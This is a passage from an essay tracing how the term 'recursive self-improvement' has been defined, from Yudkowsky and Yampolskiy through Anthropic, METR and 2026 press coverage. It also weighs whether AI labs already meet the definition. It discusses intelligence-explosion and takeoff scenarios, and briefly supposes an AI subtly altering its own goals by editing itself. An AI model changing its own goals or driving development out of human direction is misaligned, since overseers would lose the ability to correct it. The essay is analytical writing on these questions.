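In the second case, AIs everywhere help to improve AI, but hardly any of them improve themselves. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on what the "self" is, which Yudkowsky deliberately did not define precisely. He compared the problem to asking why fire is hot. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston already assumes an answer, so it is wiser to point at the orange stuff coming out of the sticks. He rejected Mahoney's later definition, under which an isolated program improves itself only if its algorithmic complexity increases. He argued that a program could fail that test and still be able to design molecular machines after a week of working on its own code.

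His working notion covered an AI, or a population of AIs, that rewrites its code, writes a successor, writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more computer time. He used "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

This is far wider than his 2008 definition, which covered only an AI rewriting its own algorithms. The wider definition avoids disputes over terminology, but it also includes some trivial cases. For example, an AI that rents a second server can solve more problems, though it may be no better at finding improvements than before.

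### Keeping the process apart from the explosion

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger readership, and its publisher asks in the book's description whether people will be able to build a "seed AI". In the passage that Cunningham quotes, an early version of an AI designs an improved version of itself, and this "recursive self-improvement" might continue "long enough to result in an intelligence explosion". The word "might" makes the explosion a possible result of RSI rather than part of its meaning. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* also separates the two. It argues against the hypothesis that RSI will make AIs' general intelligence grow at an accelerating rate and so cause a break in human history.

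Not everyone was so careful. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* complains that people often use "self-improving artificial intelligence" as "magic words" that explain everything.

Yampolskiy tried to fix this in 2015 by sorting self-changing software into three classes. Self-modification changes the code without improving it, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Plain self-improvement improves the software by a fixed method, as a genetic algorithm does, and soon reaches diminishing returns. A recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better", and can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one more than once.

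Yampolskiy's classes distinguish rewriting from improving. They also exclude renting a server or buying more memory from recursive self-improvement, though engineering a faster type of memory may count. Yudkowsky's 2013 notion includes both buying memory and engineering a faster type.

But Yampolskiy also made growth part of the definition again by describing a true RSI system as free from diminishing returns. He knew of no working example. There could hardly have been one by his standard, since a program that improved its own ability to improve but then slowed down, as EURISKO did, would not qualify.

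He also questioned the word "self", because if a system replaces most of its code in every generation, it is hard to say what has improved. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", and described the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This description is close to Good's chain of machines and to what AI companies would mean by the term a decade later.

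He was less consistent about people and AIs working together. He classed such teams as "indirect" RSI, but wrote that because the scientists "remain unenhanced", one can't really speak of self-improvement. This left it unclear whether such teams, the most common arrangement in 2026, met his definition.

### From rewriting code to building a successor

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that would read and rewrite its own source code. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, whose abilities come mostly from billions of numbers set by training. The code that runs a finished model is comparatively short, and rewriting it mainly makes the model faster. To get a much better model, a company usually trains a new one with better data, a better method or more computing power. An AI can contribute most by working on that training, which produces a separate AI.

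The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls an AI modifying itself "hard" RSI and an AI creating a successor "easy" RSI. It says that only easy RSI risks misalignment, meaning that the AI's goals differ from the intended ones, because hard RSI produces no successor to misalign. This doesn't follow, since an AI could subtly alter its own goals by editing itself, as Omohundro had pointed out in 2008.

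Cunningham's catalogue lists no work under "recursive self-improvement" between Bostrom's in 2014 and one from 2026, though the gap is partly due to the omission of Yampolskiy. Writers in between coined names such as "software intelligence explosion" and "ASARA", for AI systems that automate AI research. Yudkowsky had described a mind, but Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 definition of ASARA describes a company's workforce: AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast. This amounts to 900 times the research labour, without any AI having to modify its own code.

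Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also used a plain name at first. In issue 455 of the newsletter Import AI, Clark wrote of "no-human-involved AI R&D", carried out by an AI that could plausibly build its own successor. Cunningham dates the issue to 2025, but it probably appeared in early May 2026, since it came five issues before the one dated 8 June 2026. A month later, Clark was calling the same thing recursive self-improvement.

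### One company, two meanings

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Clark used RSI to mean an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They wrote that "We are not there yet" and that RSI was not inevitable. Their definition does not require the AI to understand its own workings, as a seed AI had to. Nor does it require the successor to be better at designing successors, though Favaro and Clark clearly expected it to be. It does exclude human participation, whereas in 2002 Yudkowsky had expected programmers to do much of the work for a long time.

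The press repeated the strict definition. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted the post's prediction that each version of Claude could build the next, and Fortune (2026) gave much the same definition a day later.

Favaro and Clark also described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AIs do most of the work of AI development, but people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AIs reach "full" recursive self-improvement. They thought the second was most likely. The word "full" implies a partial kind, which their definition does not allow for.

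Four days later, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, distinguished a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". He put the chance of the maximalist version by the end of 2028 at 60%, and thought the prosaic version had already started at Anthropic. Within a week, Clark had therefore written both that RSI had not arrived and that it had begun. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to the maximalist version and the second to the prosaic one.

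The looser sense had been in the news a month earlier. On 7 May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this recursive self-improvement. That description is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the reporters' own. Someone who read the report in May and the strict definition in June might well have thought Anthropic had withdrawn a claim.

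### "Just as hard to pin down"

TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (28 May 2026) compared the term to artificial general intelligence, another goal that AI companies pursue without agreeing on what it is. The article called RSI a "three-letter byword for a cataclysmic AI takeoff", and two startups had already named themselves after recursion. It defined RSI, in its basic sense, as an AI system that can continuously upgrade itself. That definition fits a program that rewrites its own code better than it fits a company that trains a new model.

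A DeepLearning.AI article from June, also titled *RSI Is the New AGI*, reported that OpenAI saw "early signs" of RSI in its current systems and that the Japanese company Sakana AI had opened an RSI Lab. It also reported that many observers thought agents that carry out engineers' requests were a long way from running the whole effort, and that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in Anthropic's account. When OpenAI later published two pieces on the subject in one day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called RSI "their new AGI" and noted that one of the pieces didn't spell out the acronym.

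On 22 July, researchers at METR sorted the current meanings of RSI by how strict they are. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement. Others require enough feedback for growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark require full autonomy. METR's researchers decided not to use RSI as a technical term. They asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which is the same idea as the Transcend Point of 1998. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is almost the same quantity Yudkowsky had needed for his argument with Hanson. METR called its own estimates for the model "very loose".

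Five weeks later, Ord instead kept the term and used it "very inclusively", for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AIs doing all of it.

Usage of the term had not settled by autumn. In *Import AI 482*, Clark discussed AscendGYM, a Chinese test of how well AI models can speed up low-level programs for Huawei's chips. He called such software one of the "ingredients for Chinese RSI", because AIs that build themselves must be able to improve the software they train and run on. Claude Opus 5, an American model, did best in the tests. If an American model speeds up programs for Chinese chips, and a company then uses those chips to train a Chinese model, the "self" that improves is at best a country's AI industry.

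### Does a laboratory improve itself?

Anthropic's figures for spring 2026 are a good test of the original definitions. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a recurring test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. People still chose most of the goals, and human review of Claude's code had become a bottleneck.

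This can reasonably be called recursive self-improvement. In the 2001 glossary, Yudkowsky allowed that a recursively self-improving AI could be primitive, and he did not say that it had to work alone. His 2002 test was whether improving the content base makes the improver more intelligent. In the laboratory, the improver is the staff and Claude, and the content base includes the methods for training the next Claude. Once that model is ready, it becomes part of the improver. Hall had already treated the scientific community as a single improving system, and a company is a smaller, better coordinated one.

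The first argument against calling this recursive self-improvement is that the model doesn't change itself. Yudkowsky was writing about one AI designed to understand itself, whereas Mythos Preview helps produce a different model when it works on training code. Yudkowsky also reserved "true recursive self-improvement" for an AI that understands how its parts work together, and a model can improve a training program without understanding how the resulting network thinks. The staff's brains don't change either, just as those of Engelbart's team didn't.

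The objection about successors is the weakest of these. Yampolskiy found that any system that thoroughly rewrites itself becomes a different system, and Perry's program, which everyone took for an attempt at self-improvement, worked by replacing the copy that made the changes with the copy it had changed. The comparison with Engelbart is also limited, because a computer mouse does none of the thinking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed all the experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

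The objection about understanding is harder to answer. So the laboratory probably meets the 2002 definition of strong self-improvement, provided the company counts as the system, but not the stricter standard for "true" RSI in the same chapter. Other definitions divide over it too:

| Definition | Anthropic in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms | No, since each model works on the next one's |
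| Yudkowsky, 2013: anything that adds problem-solving ability to the system | Yes |
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | At most "indirect" RSI, because the staff are unenhanced |
| Anthropic, June 2026: full autonomy | No |
| Clark, June 2026: the "prosaic" sense | Yes, by Clark's own reading of the evidence |

The loop can be closed, with each model helping to build a better one, even after development has almost stopped getting faster. Suppose that building a new model takes 100 days, 80 for coding and experiments and 20 for people's decisions and reviews. A model that makes the coding and experiments eight times as fast cuts the total to 30 days, saving 70. If its successor makes them sixteen times as fast as they were originally, the total falls to 25 days, saving only 5 more.

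To keep it going, the models would also have to take over the decisions. Anthropic tested this by picking 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn and asking various models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged that Claude Opus 4.5 chose better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, released a few months later, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

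To test how strong the loop is, a company could give similar teams the same computing power, but an older model to one and a newer model to the other, and compare how much each team improves the next model. This would be more direct evidence than the amount of code Claude writes, which can't settle the question. If the newer model's advantage grew from one generation to the next, that would be evidence for the kind of growth Yudkowsky predicted in 1998. If it shrank, Hanson's list of ever harder improvements would describe the process better.
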